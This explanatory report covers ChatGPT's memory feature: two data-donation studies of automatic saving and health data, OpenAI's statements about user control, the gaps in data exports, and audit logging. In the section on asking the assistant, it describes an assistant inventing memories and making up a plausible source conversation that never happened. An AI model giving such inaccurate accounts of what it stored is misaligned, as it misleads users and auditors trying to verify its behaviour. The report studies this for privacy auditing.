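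Nine per cent of entries had weak or no support, lower than the 17 to 21 per cent that Liu and Zhao found to be unsupported in controlled tests. However, different models wrote the entries, and Liu and Zhao required evidence for every part of an entry's meaning.

### A larger study of health information

In September 2026, a second study used the same traces of the bio tool. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated that February. The donors had used ChatGPT's "Export data" feature instead of a GDPR access request. Software removed names, places and other identifying details before the analysis.

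The researchers searched for commands such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. To catch misspellings, they also accepted phrases at least 80 per cent similar to a listed command. Of 7,051 memory updates, 4.64 per cent followed a direct command and the rest were automatic. This search covered more languages than the first study's and allowed for misspellings, so the similar result makes it less likely that the first study missed many requests because of language or spelling. Both searches could miss requests that didn't use the expected words.

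| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | 80, mostly in the US and Europe | 1,057 in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan |
| Donors with memory records | 65 | 766 |
| Memory records | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| Data collected | July 2025 to January 2026 | February 2026 |
| Made on request | 4% | 4.64% |
| Sensitive content | 7% in the GDPR's special categories | 41% classed as health-related |

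The studies' records may not be equivalent units. Zaman and Hoque state that each of their records corresponds to a separate conversation, and they joined entries together before classifying them. The first study found nearly two entries per conversation. If some of the 7,051 records contain several entries, a record would count as health-related even if only one of its entries was.

The 41 per cent figure also depends on a very broad definition of health information. Of the 2,899 records in this group, 1,805 are in a category for age, gender or occupation given as context for a medical question. A memory that a user is a 30-year-old teacher could easily be put in this category. Another 496 records concern habits such as diet and exercise. Without these two categories, 598 records remain, or 8.5 per cent of the total. Health appeared in about 4 per cent of entries in the first study, so the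 gap between the studies is much smaller than it looks.

The second study contains a further inconsistency. The same model gave each record a risk score from 1 to 5, where 1 means no personal health data. It gave 81.7 per cent of records a 1, which leaves only 18.3 per cent with any such data.

Zaman and Hoque's counts don't support their further conclusion that ChatGPT's memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnostic information. About 3.6 per cent of memory records had a high or extreme risk score, nearly the same share as for whole conversations. Symptoms made up 16 per cent of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4 per cent of those in memory.

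The paper argues more convincingly that saving a temporary complaint can make it look permanent. An assistant might store a remark about a cough from one conversation as a lasting fact about the user and bring it up months later. The counts can't show how often this happens, and neither can the paper's printed examples, because a model replaced their personal details with invented ones.

### What OpenAI says about control

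Zaman and Hoque regard the share of automatic updates as contradicting OpenAI's statements about user control. They quote a help page from around February 2026 that read, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". But OpenAI had also disclosed automatic saving. When Dash and colleagues consulted the help page on 23 January 2026, it stated that ChatGPT might save useful details "without you needing to ask".

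OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes user control mainly as the ability to view memories, delete them and switch the feature off. Users can do all of this without having requested each memory. The studies show that people rarely asked for a memory directly, but they do not show how many people knew about the memories saved automatically or were content to keep them.

The evidence conflicts more clearly with OpenAI's statements about sensitive information. In a September 2026 copy of *Your Year with ChatGPT*, OpenAI states that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. In the first study, about 143 of the 2,050 entries (7 per cent) were in special categories, but the researchers detected only 84 requests of any kind. Even if every request had concerned sensitive information, about 60 sensitive entries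 would have had no request. Classification errors make this number rough, and training a model to avoid something doesn't guarantee that it will.

On the same page, OpenAI states that ChatGPT notifies users when it saves or updates a memory. Zaman and Hoque tested this and found that the notification did not always appear, though they don't report how many tests they ran.

### What an export leaves out

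An exported history records past writes and may not match the current store. If Dana deleted the memory of her Leeds address in the settings, the conversation that created it would still contain the bio tool's messages, so a researcher could wrongly count the address as a current memory. Deleting a chat also doesn't delete its memories, so if Dana deleted the chat about her move, the Bristol address could remain in the store with no trace in the export.

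The exports may also miss information that never went through the bio tool. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT has been able since April 2025 to use past conversations as well as its list of saved memories. A background process called "dreaming" selects information from the chat history. Both studies collected their data after the April 2025 change but counted only the bio tool's entries, so they probably missed part of what ChatGPT could use.

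Researchers may no longer be able to repeat the studies with new data. In September 2026, Zaman and Hoque reported that ChatGPT showed a memory summary by default instead of individual entries, and that, as far as they knew, current exports no longer contained memory entries. Users could in principle request more than the standard download under Article 15, because the right of access covers personal data in general. Neither study tested what OpenAI would supply in response to such a request.

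Donors are also not a random sample of users. The first study required frequent use, the second left out people with ten messages or fewer, and both relied on people willing to give researchers their private conversations. Nearly three quarters of the donors in the first study were men, as were two thirds in the second. People with the most sensitive histories may be the least willing to donate, so both studies may understate how much sensitive information ChatGPT saves.

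Heavy users also have more influence on percentages calculated over entries. The first study averaged 32 entries per person with memories, and the second averaged 9 records. Thousands of entries from a few dozen people contain less independent evidence than the totals suggest.

### Viewing and exporting memories

Memory features change often, so auditors should record the date they check the documentation. According to a July 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, users could correct the memory summary or select "Don't mention this again". OpenAI warned that this option reduces future references to the information but doesn't delete its source. If Dana used it for her Leeds address, the assistant might stop mentioning the address but still have access to the chat that contained it. A separate option, "Delete and turn off memory", deleted the information shown in the summary but not past chats.

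As of 27 September 2026, temporary chats could still read memories without saving any, according to AI Toolbox's *How to Manage ChatGPT Memory*, a software vendor's guide based on OpenAI's help pages. Users who wanted a chat without personalization had to choose that mode before the first message.

There is less outside evidence about Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In September 2026, Zaman and Hoque reported that they found no equivalent memory data for Claude, and no specific memory field when they exported their own data from Gemini. Dash and colleagues list both products as having memory, so a missing field doesn't mean that an assistant has none. Google announced temporary chats for Gemini in 2025, according to the title of a company post in their references.

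Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, is easier to inspect. According to the 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues, it keeps memory in files whose location shows where they apply, for example to one project or one user. Ding and colleagues also reviewed the published controls of several other assistants. Most let people edit or disable memories but rarely showed how one memory had been derived from another.

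### Asking the assistant what it remembers

The simplest way to investigate a live assistant is to ask it, "What do you remember about me?" OpenAI listed this as an option in July 2026. Asking can uncover an unwanted memory, but it is a poor way to compile a complete list of memories.

The assistant can leave things out because its search didn't return them or because the model didn't consider them worth mentioning. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, in OpenAI's internal evaluations, factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026. The article doesn't explain how OpenAI measured this. If each of 20 facts independently had an 82.8 per cent chance of appearing in the answer, though, a complete list would appear only

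$$0.828^{20} \approx 2\%$$

of the time.

The assistant can also invent a memory, or infer one from the current conversation. If Dana asked about recipes and then about her memories, it might tell her that she enjoys cooking. But a statement missing from the list of saved memories could come from an old chat instead.

The assistant's answers about where a memory came from are even less reliable. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* states that memories are not linked to specific conversations. If Dana asked why the assistant thought she was looking for a job, it might describe a plausible conversation that never took place. With an export like those in the two studies, she could find the actual message about her brother's CV.

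Specific questions are more informative, as they are with a fixed copy, and asking about something Dana never mentioned can again reveal invented answers. Ding and colleagues take a similar approach in a protocol for testing memory systems. They ask neutral questions about particular items and use a program to determine from the answers whether the system followed the rules, rather than accepting the system's own claim that it did.

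An ordinary chat may itself be saved, so a temporary chat with memories enabled is safer for a read-only audit. But an auditor without access to the system's internals can't tell whether even a temporary chat updates access metadata.

### Records of reads and writes

Suppose Dana's assistant sent a parcel to her old address in Leeds on 14 June, two days after saving her new one. On 1 July an auditor opens the store and finds both addresses. The memory search might have returned only the Leeds address, or it might have returned both and the model chose the wrong one. The model might also have copied the Leeds address from an old invoice that Dana had pasted into the chat. The store would look the same in all three cases, so the auditor can't tell from its current contents which one happened.

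A log made at the time would narrow down the explanations:

| Time | Operation | Entry | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 18:02 | Write | 5 (Bristol) | Dana's message about moving |
| 14 June, 09:15 | Read | 1 (Leeds) | Her question about the courier |
| 14 June, 09:16 | Action | None | Parcel order with the Leeds address |

The second line shows that the search returned only the Leeds entry. The model could still have taken the address from the invoice. To check, the auditor would also need the full prompt, and could rerun the request without entry 1. The log should include the text of each entry as the model received it, because the system may rewrite the entry later.

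The ChatGPT exports contained part of such a log. They recorded many memory writes and the messages that triggered them, but neither study reports a record of which memories ChatGPT used for each answer. The exports could therefore show where a memory came from, but not whether it had influenced any answer.

Du recommends logging every write, read, update and deletion, along with its time, its context and the entries involved. He also suggests a "memory diff", which shows what changed in the store between two turns of a conversation. In Dana's case, a diff would have shown a new entry about a job search right after she asked for help with her brother's CV. Du reports that some development teams find diffs more useful than ordinary logs, but gives no measurements. He adds that research papers rarely discuss these tools.

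The survey by Ding and colleagues covers 435 works, of which 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. Provenance comes up in 153, auditing in 88, and reversing the effects of a bad entry in only 27. None of those 27 reports how often such a reversal succeeds after a store has been corrupted, or what resources it takes.

These are counts of publications, including benchmarks and other surveys, so they don't show what share of deployed assistants keep adequate records. A publication could also count towards provenance even if the system it describes keeps too little of it to explain an action. The researchers searched specifically for work on auditing and recovery, so these topics are probably even rarer in the literature as a whole.

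Ding and colleagues also ran a small test of what seven memory systems record in nine scenarios, such as a withdrawn permission or a request to delete an address. They checked the systems against 15 requirements for a well-run system. Three systems that kept the original text met 7 of the 15, and a local installation of Mem0 met 3. The text-based systems could usually tell that something had been deleted, but failed when a task required a record of current permissions, conflicting instructions or reversed actions.

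A system with no memory met none of the 15 requirements but passed all 41 checks for leaks and other forbidden behaviour. An audit that looked only for leaks would have given it a perfect score. A reference program met all 15 requirements, but the researchers had built it to follow the same rules, so its success shows only that they can be met. They didn't test whether adding the missing records to an ordinary memory system would fix its failures.

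Detailed logs can conflict with deletion because the text of a deleted entry can survive in a log, as it can in saved versions. The developer could store the text separately and record only an entry number in the log, so the text can be erased later. An auditor would then know that a deleted entry had reached the model before it ordered the parcel, but not what the entry contained.
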